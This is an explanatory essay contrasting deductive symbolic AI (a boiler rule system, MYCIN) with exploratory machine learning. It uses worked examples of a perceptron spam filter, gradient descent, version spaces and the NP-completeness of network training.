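# Deductive and exploratory explanation of learning systems, and the contrast with symbolic AI

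## Algorithms, symbolic programs and trained networks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing concerned with machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a text or playing chess. People have built such machines in two main ways. In symbolic AI, people write down the relevant knowledge as explicit rules or statements, and a general procedure draws conclusions from them. In machine learning, people collect examples of what they want, and a procedure adjusts numbers inside the machine until its outputs fit the examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) makes the usual distinction between expert systems, the best-known symbolic programs, which are rule-based, and machine learning, which is data-driven. The general-purpose systems that now write text, make images and operate computers all come from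 machine learning, specifically from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as deep learning on very large sets of data.

Textbooks often distinguish symbolic AI from machine learning by what people put in and what comes out. *What is an ML algorithm?*, a section of an online book, summarises the version in François Chollet and J. J. Allaire's 2018 programming manual. In symbolic AI, people put in rules and data and get answers, while in machine learning they put in data and the answers and get rules. Whether this makes symbolic AI deductive and machine learning exploratory depends on whether "deductive" describes how a system is made, how it operates, how it is used in science, or how people explain it. The case for these labels is that symbolic AI works out what follows from a known algorithm, while machine learning looks for an algorithm that yields outputs chosen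 in advance.

### Algorithms and running them

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. The classic example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two whole numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and keeps dividing each divisor by the remainder it left. When the remainder is zero, the last divisor is the answer.

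Running an algorithm means carrying out its steps on a particular input. Given 48 and 36, Euclid's algorithm divides 48 by 36, which leaves 12, and then 36 by 12, which leaves 0, so the output is 12. Someone who doesn't know what a common divisor is could do this with pencil and paper and get the same result as a computer, because no step requires judgement. Other algorithms produce the same output through different steps. For example, trying 36, 35, 34 and so on until a number divides both 48 and 36 also gives 12, but takes more work.

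### A symbolic program

Here is a very small symbolic program for finding out why a house is cold. It holds three if-then rules:

1. If the room is colder than the thermostat setting and the burner is off, then the boiler has a fault.
2. If the boiler has a fault and the gas pressure is low, then the gas supply is the cause.
3. If the boiler has a fault and the gas pressure is normal, then the igniter is the cause.

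The user enters three facts: the room is colder than the setting, the burner is off, and the gas pressure is low. The program then applies an inference rule, which allows a new statement to be derived from statements of a certain form. Here the rule is modus ponens, which derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. In the first inference step, the program compares rule 1 with the list of facts, finds both of its conditions there, and adds "the boiler has a fault" to the list. In the second, it uses rule 2 to add "the gas supply is the cause". Rule 3 does not apply because the gas pressure is not normal.

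This description uses the word "rule" in two senses. The three if-then rules contain all the information the program has about boilers. Modus ponens is a rule of inference and contains nothing about boilers, so a programmer could replace the three rules with several hundred about infections and leave the inference procedure unchanged. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recall in *Symbols and Neurons* that MYCIN, an early medical expert system, worked with if-then rules of this sort and could show its users which of them had led to a diagnosis.

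### A trained network

An artificial neural network consists of many units called artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, called the input's weight, and adds up the products. If the sum reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron outputs 1; otherwise, it outputs 0.

Suppose someone wants such a neuron to filter mail. The first input is 1 if a message contains the word "prize", and 0 otherwise. The second input is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book, and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 sends the message to the spam folder. The weights start at 0.6 and 0.2, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and the threshold is 0.5. A friend in the address book writes about a school prize, so both inputs are 1. The sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the message goes to spam, although the user has labelled it 0, meaning not spam.

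A simple update formula corrects the weights after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (wanted output − actual output) × input

The factor 0.2, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. The wanted output minus the actual output is 0 − 1 = −1, and both inputs are 1, so each weight drops by 0.2, to 0.4 and 0.0. With these weights the friend's message gives a sum of 0.4 and stays out of the spam folder. The repair has a cost, though. A stranger's message about a prize (inputs 1 and 0) ought to count as spam, and its sum is now 0.4 as well. So the procedure has to go on, taking the two messages in turn:

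| Message (inputs) | Weights before | Sum | Output | Wanted | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4, 0.0 |
| Stranger (1, 0) | 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0.0 |
| Friend (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| Stranger (1, 0) | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6, −0.2 |
| Friend (1, 1) | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Stranger (1, 0) | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | no change |

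After four updates both outputs are right. Messages without the word "prize" give sums of 0 or −0.2 and reach the inbox. The neuron therefore sorts mail exactly as the rule "if the message contains 'prize' and the sender is not in the address book, then it is spam" would, although nobody wrote that rule into it. Weights of 0.7 and −0.3 would sort every message the same way as 0.6 and −0.2.

This formula suits a single neuron whose output is either right or wrong. Larger networks need a finer measure of error, so they use a loss function, which gives a single number for how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024, *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*). Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it calculates the slope of the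 loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

The mail filter can also illustrate this if one removes the threshold and uses the sum as the output. With the starting weights, the friend's message gives 0.8 when the target is 0, so the squared error is 0.64. The slope for each weight is 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, each weight falls by 0.16, to 0.44 and 0.04. The output is then 0.48 and the squared error about 0.23. In a network with many layers, the slopes take more work to calculate, but each weight still moves against its own slope. Termine et al. class the widely used stochastic version of gradient descent as a search heuristic. The word "search" fits because the procedure goes downhill from its starting point, with no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point.

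### The learning algorithm and what it produces

The learning algorithm is the hand-written procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training data, and the trained network is the result. Karpathy's *microgpt* presents an example small enough to survey in full, 200 lines of Python that train and then run a tiny GPT-type language network. The training data are about 32,000 first names. Given the beginning of a name, the network assigns a probability to each of 27 possible continuations, the 26 letters and an end marker. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct continuation, so random guessing scores about 3.3 (the logarithm of 27). The network has 4,192 weights, which start as small random numbers. In each of 1,000 training steps, the program takes one name, calculates the loss and its slope with respect to each weight, and adjusts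 the weights. By the end, the loss is around 2.37, and the network produces invented names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

Karpathy wrote the learning algorithm and the layout of the network, meaning which sums and products it forms and in what order, but he did not write the 4,192 final values of the weights. With random weights, the network produces gibberish. The layout and the final values together are an algorithm in the full sense, since a finite series of exact operations, such as multiplications and additions, leads from the letters "ka" to 27 probabilities. This algorithm turns the beginning of a name into probabilities for the next letter, while the learning algorithm turns names into weights. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes the relation as "using algorithms to automatically improve the performance of other algorithms".

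Training changes the weights, while running the system uses them, without changing them, to calculate an output from a new input, as in the last two rows of the table above. Developers can improve a system through either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training, which is further adjustment after the initial training, and from using more computation when running the system.

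The two algorithms also grow at very different rates. Karpathy says that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI network, has 1.6 billion weights and that current large language networks have hundreds of billions. Yet he also says that his 200 lines contain the full algorithm and that everything else is efficiency. That is fair for basic training but less so for finished products, because post-training now contributes so much to them. Even so, a person can read the learning algorithm in an afternoon but could never read all the weights of a current network.

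### Two meanings of "model"

Engineers call the trained network a model, a word scientists already used for something else. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (Neupert, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in the natural sciences as a deliberately simplified conceptual representation of a small part of the world. Examples include the Bohr model of the atom and a small aeroplane in a wind tunnel. People build such models because they are easier to study than the original. The mail filter is a model only in the engineers' sense, because it doesn't represent anything and its owner only needs it to remove spam.

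It is safer to use separate names for the two senses of "model": "trained network" for the engineers' sense, and "explanatory model" for a simplified description or stand-in that someone uses to explain why or how a thing behaves as it does. One object can be both. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) contrasts two uses of the same trained network. A company that wants automated decisions will often train many slightly different networks, pool their outputs for better accuracy, and rarely ask what relationships in the world lie behind the predictions. On this account, a scientist who wants insight has to turn the trained network into an explanatory model by extracting the mechanisms that drive the behaviour, asking what would have happened under other conditions, and testing hypotheses.

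A trained network can also be the thing that needs a stand-in. A short list of rules or a small decision tree may imitate a large network closely enough to show roughly which inputs matter. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares these surrogates with the toy models of science, but notes that a toy model targets a phenomenon in the world while a surrogate targets another model. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023), a review of research on explanation, found ambiguity in that research over whether the goal was to understand the trained network or the domain it had learned from. The question "Why does this message count as spam?" is ambiguous in the same way, because one could answer it by citing the weights 0.6 and −0.2 or by describing the habits of swindlers.

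### The question in four parts

To ask whether a system is deductive or exploratory is, then, to ask at least four things.

1. Did people write its algorithm, or did a search find it?
2. Does running it derive an output from the algorithm and the input?
3. If someone uses it as a model of something else, does a theory of that thing guide the use, or does the user proceed without one?
4. Do people explain its behaviour by deducing it from stated premises, or by exploring, which means varying conditions and observing what changes?

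The boiler program and the mail filter differ on question 1, because a person wrote the boiler rules and a search found the filter's weights. The answer to question 2 is the same for both. In the filter, 0.6 − 0.2 is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the output is 0. This follows as strictly as the conclusion that the boiler has a fault.

Question 3 can be answered for either of them only once someone uses it as a model, and such uses vary. Greif (2019), in *Exploring Minds. Modes of Modelling and Simulation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes theory-guided from pre-theoretic models of the mind and compares this to the distinction between analytic and exploratory simulation. Motesharei (2026), in *Exploration Before Representation*, argues that scientists at many stages of their work use trained networks mainly to explore, leaving the question of whether the network represents its target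 for later.

As for question 4, the mail filter allows both kinds of explanation. Anyone who has the weights can deduce the output for all four combinations of inputs. Anyone who lacks them can send test messages and arrive at the same rule by trial. (Philosophers have a stricter standard, the deductive-nomological account, on which an explanation must derive the event from a law of nature and the particular circumstances.)

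People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The textbook contrast, in which symbolic programs use rules to produce answers while machine learning uses answers to produce rules, makes this mistake because it compares running a symbolic program with building a trained network. Someone had to devise the boiler rules, and the mail filter also turns data into answers once it is trained. Chollet and Allaire's own passage adds that the learned rules then apply to new data, but people often repeat the contrast without that sentence.

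Philosophers of science sometimes confuse building a network with using it. Termine and his co-authors think that scientists can build and train a network with relatively little theory of physics or biology, but still need such theory to apply the network in their field and interpret its output. They therefore find it too simple to say either that machine learning dispenses with theories of the subject matter, as some philosophers have argued, or that theory enters at every stage, as others have.

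An exact run of a model can also be mistaken for an explanation of it. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that transparency depends partly on whether a person can discern a model's steps and how they relate to the world. He considers it naive to expect computer models to be paradigms of transparency just because they consist entirely of definite steps. Karpathy's network supports his point despite its modest size. Every multiplication behind the name "karai" can be inspected, but a full printout of them would not help most readers understand why the network produced that name.

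Perhaps the most common inference is from how a system was built to how it can be explained. *Symbolic Computation in Software Science* (2021) contrasts algorithms that people or programs reason out from a general specification with algorithms that machine learning obtains from examples. It considers machine learning deficient because its algorithms only give the desired answers in sufficiently many cases. That is a reasonable description of what training produces, but it does not rule out explaining the result afterwards. Of the 273 studies that Stan et al. reviewed, 79 extract rules, decision trees or other symbolic descriptions from trained networks. It is harder to say how faithful those descriptions are, since the review found that researchers evaluate them in very different ways and seldom test them on human users.

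## Deriving an output and searching for an algorithm

Let A(x) be the output that algorithm A gives on input x. Running the boiler program works in the forward direction, from a known A and x to A(x). Training the mail filter works in the inverse direction. It starts with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), each an input with its desired output, and a class C of candidate algorithms, and searches for an A in C such that A(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. The mail filter had two pairs, each a message with its label, and C contained every neuron with two weights and a threshold of 0.5.

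Chollet and Allaire's scheme of rules, data and answers, summarised in *What is an ML algorithm?*, has nearly this form. But it omits C, and without C the data and answers rarely determine the rules. Suppose the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 5). If C contains only straight lines, y = 2x + 1 is the only solution. If C also contains parabolas, y = x² − x + 3 fits just as well, as do infinitely many other parabolas.

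An inverse task does not always require trial and error. For the straight line, two equations give the slope and height directly. Buchberger, in *Symbolic Computation in Software Science*, counts fitting lines and polynomials to points among the older problems of learning from examples. The term "inverse" therefore describes what someone has and what they want, without specifying the method they use to get it.

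### What a success establishes

An ordinary algorithm gives one output for each input, so a forward task has one right answer, while an inverse task may have none, one or many. An inverse task has no right answer when two labels contradict each other or when C is too narrow. Both happen with real data, so learning algorithms usually accept a low loss instead of requiring a perfect fit.

If the premises of a derivation are certain, so is its result. If the boiler rules and the three facts are true, then the gas supply is the cause, and no further evidence could overturn that conclusion. If a rule is false, however, a valid derivation can produce a false diagnosis. A successful search establishes only that A gives the desired output for the m pairs, which anyone can check by running A on each input. The fit alone doesn't establish that A will give the desired output for any other input.

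This weakness comes from the list. When people can state in general terms what they want, the inverse task can end in a proof. Buchberger writes such a specification as a condition P[x, y] on inputs x and outputs y, and asks for an algorithm A that satisfies P[x, A(x)] for all x. In one of his examples, a calendar program has to detect when two appointments clash, and the specification is that they clash if some moment falls within both. A procedure from logic called quantifier elimination turns this into a test that a program can run, which checks whether one appointment starts during the other. This algorithm is correct for every pair of appointments because it follows from the specification.

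Buchberger also put the calendar problem to several fairly experienced developers. A few proposed checking whether the first appointment starts or ends during the second. This test misses the conflict when the first appointment runs from 9 to 12 and the second from 10 to 11. It would agree with the correct test on any list of examples in which the first appointment never encloses the second, so checking against such a list would not expose the mistake.

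Buchberger places machine learning within what he calls automatic programming, the use of algorithms to turn a problem into a program that solves it. He says machine learning is special because the problem is given through examples, since nobody can feasibly spell out P. He illustrates this with the task of deciding whether an English sentence reports that somebody cooperates with somebody else. Any definition of "cooperate" soon needs exceptions and further definitions, so people instead collect sentences with the right answers and train on those.

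### Five labelled messages

The mail filter can show how much a list of examples leaves open. Give it a third input, which is 1 if the message contains a link. Three yes/no inputs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A filter assigns 0 or 1 to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, where a function is the complete table of outputs, whatever steps produce them. Suppose the user has labelled five kinds, with 1 for spam:

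| Prize | Address book | Link | Label | Prize rule | Link rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old rule, the prize rule, a message is spam if it contains "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. The link rule is the same, except that the message must contain a link instead of "prize". Both rules fit all five labels.

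Each label halves the number of functions that fit, from 256 to 128 and so on down to 8. On each unlabelled row, four of these eight functions give 1 and four give 0. The split is even because every function that fits has a counterpart that also fits and differs only on that row. With more labels, the split would stay even on any row still unlabelled. After seven labels, two functions would fit, one giving 1 on the remaining row and the other giving 0.

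Underdetermination means that several algorithms or explanations fit all the evidence. It arises here at two levels, because eight functions fit the labels and many algorithms compute each function. A programmer could implement the prize rule as two nested questions, as a table with eight entries, or as a neuron with weights 0.6, −0.2 and 0. Labels on all eight rows would show which function is correct, but not which algorithm computes it. This matters to anyone trying to work out which algorithm a trained network uses.

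### Generalization as search

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard account of learning as search in his 1982 paper *Generalization as Search*. A learner searches a space of hypotheses for those that fit all the examples, and these make up the version space. Mitchell ordered hypotheses from specific to general, so a learner can keep track of a large version space by storing only its most specific and most general members.

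With all 256 functions as hypotheses, the version space contains the eight functions that remain, and it doesn't determine the label of any new message. A learner restricted to conjunctions, which require, forbid or ignore each of the three features, has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses, and three of them fit the labels. The prize rule and the link rule are the most general. The most specific requires "prize", a link and a sender who is not in the address book. All three classify a friend's message with "prize" but no link as not spam, although the user never labelled a message of that kind. They still differ on some messages from strangers. If the user marks a stranger's message with "prize" but no link as spam, only the prize rule still fits.

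*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of an AI textbook, explains a similar prediction in this way. Its learner has seen 5 of 16 possible combinations and can classify some of the others only because every hypothesis must be a conjunction. The textbook calls this requirement a restriction bias. Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalization to another, other than consistency with the examples, so the term doesn't imply unfairness. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it.

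A restriction can also exclude every candidate that fits the data. If the user labels the friend's prize message as spam, even by mistake, no conjunction fits all six labels and the version space is empty. *Generalizing Version Spaces* identifies the demand for strict consistency with the data as a fundamental limitation of the method. Its partial remedy is to learn by intersecting version spaces, which may then contain sets of candidates chosen by criteria other than strict consistency.

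Instead of excluding hypotheses, a learning program can rank them. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions, can express all 256 functions, but programs that learn them prefer small trees. In the example, the prize rule and the link rule tie because each needs two questions, so the order in which the program builds the tree decides between them. If it asks about "prize" first, it can reach only the prize rule without asking an unnecessary question. If it asks about the address book first, it can still reach either rule. The textbook calls this dependence on the procedure a search bias.

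The neuron also has such biases, although nobody wrote them down as preferences. Its layout excludes three of the eight functions that fit, because no choice of three weights produces them at a threshold of 0.5. Its starting weights also affect which rule it learns. When the update formula from the original mail filter goes through the five labelled messages repeatedly in table order, starting weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 lead to four corrections and final weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0, which give the prize rule. Starting weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 lead to six corrections and final weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, which give the link rule. Both filters classify every labelled message correctly, but they disagree about two of the other three kinds of message.

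The more hypotheses a learner's bias excludes, the fewer examples it needs. *Learning and Reasoning* (Dietterich, 2003) gives the rough rule that the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With n yes/no inputs there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 2ⁿ, the number of rows in the full table. So a learner that allows every function needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows as fast as the table. There are only 3ⁿ conjunctions, and the base-2 logarithm of 3ⁿ is about 1.6n. For 30 inputs, that is about 48, compared with more than a billion rows. Restricting the learner to conjunctions helps only if some conjunction is close to the true function, which the examples cannot guarantee.

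### The cost of finding a fit

A computer can try all 256 functions of three binary inputs. Four inputs allow 65,536 functions, and six allow more than 18 quintillion, so exhaustive trial soon becomes impractical. Testing a single candidate still takes little computation, because it needs only one forward run for each example.

This gap between finding and checking is not specific to neural networks. Computer scientists study it under the name NP. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example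 of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can easily check a proposed proof line by line, but finding one may be intractable.

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that even a tiny network can pose a problem of this kind. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two neurons each receive all the inputs, and a third receives their outputs and gives the answer. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network give the right answer for every example in a given list.

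Their proof converts another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. In set splitting, one has some items and several groups of those items, and has to divide the items between two boxes so that no group lies entirely in one box. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, it works to put item 2 in a box by itself. Blum and Rivest build the training examples as follows:

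1. For each item, they add an example in which only that item's input is 1, and the network must reject it.
2. For each group, they add an example in which the inputs of all its members are 1, and the network must accept it.
3. They add the example in which every input is 0, and the network must accept it.
4. They add six examples on three extra inputs, which rule out other ways for the output neuron to combine the two answers it receives.

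The network now has to accept an example exactly when both of the first two neurons accept it. Each single-item example must therefore be rejected by one of these neurons, and the items a neuron rejects form its box. If a whole group were in one box, each member's weight would be below that neuron's threshold. The threshold cannot be above 0, because the neuron accepts the all-zero example, so the sum of the members' weights would be lower still. The neuron would then reject the group's example, which the network has to accept. Hence fitting weights exist exactly when the items can be divided between two boxes without putting a whole group in one box. A fast method for deciding whether a network can fit its examples would therefore give a fast method for set splitting and every other problem in NP.

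The theorem covers the worst case and requires a perfect fit. Allowing some errors does not always make training easier. Blum and Rivest report that J. Stephen Judd had already proved a similar result for a wider class of networks that only needed to get two thirds of the examples right. Changing the network can help more. If the output neuron of the small network computes "exactly one of the two", training is still NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But a single neuron can fit any examples that this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, this requires 4,950 additional products. By Dietterich's rule, though, a larger class of candidates takes more examples to narrow down.

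Blum and Rivest left open whether their result holds for neurons with smooth outputs, which suit gradient descent better than a sudden jump from 0 to 1. Others later proved similar results for some small networks with continuous outputs, although the problem becomes trivial for certain specially chosen output functions. People can still train large networks because they do not need the best possible weights for every set of data. Karpathy's network, for example, produced plausible names without a perfect fit.

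Forward computation can also take a long time. Dietterich describes an agent that has knowledge of what kinds of things exist, how they are related and what its goals are, and infers the best action from this knowledge. A medical program of this kind could in principle work out which tests and treatments to try, but the inference often takes too long. The alternative is a policy, which maps observations directly to actions. A learner can search for a good policy once, and running it then needs little or no reasoning. But a policy is less flexible. If a patient decides that missing a case of strep throat would be ten times worse than a false alarm, an inference program can use that preference at once, while a directly learned policy needs it during training.

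### Whether training is itself a derivation

One objection is that a learning algorithm is still an algorithm. If T is the learning algorithm, D the training data, and s the seed (the number from which a computer generates the apparently random starting weights), then the trained network is T(D, s), the output of a known algorithm on a known input. On parallel hardware, rounding can depend on the order of the additions, but that order can count as part of the input. Anyone who starts the three-input filter at 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and takes the messages in table order will get 0.6, −0.2 and 0. On this view, the weights are derived just as the boiler diagnosis is, and the inverse direction is only apparent.

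The objection is right about what the machine does, including during training, which is also the execution of a program. Petricek (2020) observes in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that a hand-written program and a deep network hardly differ in execution, since in both cases a machine deterministically carries out a sequence of instructions.

But the derivation from T, D and s proves only that the filter's weights end at 0.6, −0.2 and 0, not that a stranger's message about a prize is spam. With other starting weights, an equally valid derivation ends in a filter that lets the same message through if it has no link. Nothing about spam favours one set of starting weights over the other, so deriving the final weights does not justify the filter's classification of the message.

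What people knew before the run also matters, as does the description under which they knew it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* discusses a puzzle of the same form about prime numbers. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" also describes exactly one number, and a programmer could write a program that would certainly find it, but mathematicians would not say that they know that prime. The paper attributes the difference to the available algorithms. People have an algorithm that writes out the digits of any number of the form 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but they have no comparably efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime.

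Applied to training, this test gives different results for different descriptions of the same network. T efficiently computes "the weights that T reaches from D and s after 1,000 steps", so under this description the network is derived and the objection stands. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding "weights that make the three-neuron network right about all the examples", and Blum and Rivest's theorem gives reason to doubt that one exists. Developers want networks that meet descriptions of the second kind, such as "a filter that catches spam". They have T, D and s in advance, but they have to run T and test the result to learn whether T(D, s) meets such a description, so one run can be both a derivation of weights and a search for a filter.

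On this answer, whether something counts as derived depends partly on what people can prove, so a new proof can change its status. For a single neuron, a developer knows beforehand that linear programming will find weights that fit the examples if any exist, but she does not know whether the result will be right about new messages.

Surprise does not reliably distinguish searching for an algorithm from deriving an output. *What is an ML algorithm?* introduces machine learning with a question from Chollet and Allaire, who ask whether a computer could surprise people by learning a task on its own. But derived outputs can also surprise people. Hardly anyone can predict what Euclid's algorithm will give for two twenty-digit numbers, although the answer follows from the input and needs no examples.

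### What execution leaves out

The objection concerns programs only as things that machines execute, while Petricek also considers what people do with them. He starts from the physicist Percy Bridgman's idea that a concept amounts to the operations people use in applying it, so that length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts. Besides running programs, people construct, understand and verify them, and Petricek finds that deep networks differ from ordinary programs in all three respects. They differ in construction as the mail filter differs from the boiler program. Someone puzzled by a line of code can usually find a person who understands it, or once did, but someone puzzled by a weight would have to go back through the entire learning process.

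For the small filter, tracing a weight back through training is easy and informative. The address-book weight is −0.2 because the filter twice mistook a friend's message for spam, and each mistake lowered the weight by 0.2. With thousands of steps and weights, such a history would be too long to follow. Size therefore explains part of the contrast, as Petricek acknowledges. He thinks computer scientists ignore scale too easily, and points out that proving a few lines of code correct is very different from proving a compiler correct.

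The difficulty of verifying a network does not come only from its size. A programmer can prove that an ordinary program matches its specification. For a deep network, Petricek says, people can verify that it handles its weights correctly, but proving anything about what it does is tricky. Buchberger's account suggests one reason. Proving that a network recognises cooperation would require a general definition of cooperation, and people turned to examples because they had no such definition. They can still prove narrower claims without one. For example, checking all eight rows would prove that the filter never flags a message from someone in the address book, even if nobody can define spam.

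### Whether gradient descent deserves the name "search"

Trying all 256 functions is clearly a search, because it considers many candidates and rejects those that fail. Gradient descent holds one candidate at a time and never returns to an alternative it passed over, so a sceptic could say that it isn't searching any more than a ball rolling downhill is.

The sceptic has a point about some problems, where "search" is little more than a name for a slow calculation. For example, when gradient descent fits a straight line by least squares to points that determine a single best line, small enough steps lead to that line from any starting point. A formula gives the same line directly.

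In other problems, the result depends on the starting weight. For example, a toy network multiplies its input twice by a weight w, so its output is w² times the input. Its only training example has input 1 and desired output 1. The squared error is (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and its slope is 4w(w² − 1). At w = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.65, and further steps take it towards 1. From −0.5, the weight moves towards −1 in the same way. At w = 0 the slope is 0, so a weight that starts there never changes, and the error stays at 1.

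Every calculation in the run that starts at 0 correctly derives where the formula leads, but the run fails to find a weight with a low error. People call an attempt to find such a weight a search, so gradient descent is a search, though a very local one. The slope removes the need to test neighbouring settings one by one, but it gives no information about distant ones. Karpathy's 1,000 training steps left nearly all possible settings of the weights unvisited. A symbolic program that looks for a proof can fail in a similar way, since every inference it makes may be valid and none may lead to the theorem.

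## What symbolic AI derives and what it searches for

People have good reason to call symbolic AI deductive. A rule-based program's conclusion follows from its rules and the facts it received, so the chain of rules shows why the program reached it. The boiler program could print rules 1 and 2 under its diagnosis, and a heating engineer could check both. A trained network's output also follows from its weights and its input, but a list of the multiplications would not help the engineer much. Stan and colleagues credit early symbolic systems with this transparency, but add that they coped badly with complex and noisy conditions.

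### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a medical expert system, advised physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards from these goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and tried to determine whether their conditions held. Each condition then became a goal, and MYCIN asked the physician for facts along the way.

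*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints rule 37. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions because it is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN replies that it needs the category to identify the organism, and prints rule 3, which connects category to identity.

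HOW works in the opposite direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN draws these answers from the history tree, a record it keeps during the consultation. Each node is a goal, listed with the rules that MYCIN tried for it and whether each succeeded. WHY moves up the tree, and HOW searches below a goal. MYCIN can also use the tree to answer some questions about what it did not conclude, by reporting what stopped it from using the relevant rules. The programmers wrote an English template for each of the 60 basic functions that make up the rules, so MYCIN can turn any rule into a sentence, including rules added later.

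MYCIN prints the rules that it actually used, which is an advantage over a surrogate such as a small decision tree, since a surrogate can differ from the network it imitates. But MYCIN's rules only give a number for how strongly to believe a conclusion. In rule 37, that number is .8 when all the conditions certainly hold. A patient can meet every condition and still have some other organism, without any rule being false. So MYCIN's chain of rules shows how it arrived at .8 but doesn't prove what the patient has, whereas the boiler program's chain proves its conclusion if its rules and facts are true.

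### What the chain of rules leaves out

William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON, but found that the explanations helped them surprisingly little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, traces the problem to the rules. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but no rule contains this reason. MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule, but not why the rule was right. It handled every WHY as a request for the rule that needed a fact and the goal that rule served.

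The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN would ask about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) only because people had entered the rules in that order. Within rule 543, the author had a reason for placing "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but MYCIN had no record of it.

According to Clancey, the certainty numbers in causal rules combine the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who took .8 as a measure of evidence alone would misread it, and she could not discover the mistake from the chain of rules.

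Clancey gives several reasons to doubt that adding the justifications for rules as further rules would work well. The justifications have no natural stopping point, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Many causal steps are also useless for diagnosis because physicians cannot confirm them in the patient. For instance, physicians often use the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body, rather than the reverse. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. They had not been working through an unrecorded chain of reasons when they applied the rules.

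Clancey found a partial solution. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. He describes a program that explains MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to this script. For the rule that links alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program prints that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader has to supply the remaining steps. Wallis and Shortliffe found a similar gap in a MYCIN rule that combines two drugs against a serious infection but does not mention that the drugs reinforce each other. They attribute such omissions to a design aimed at efficiency.

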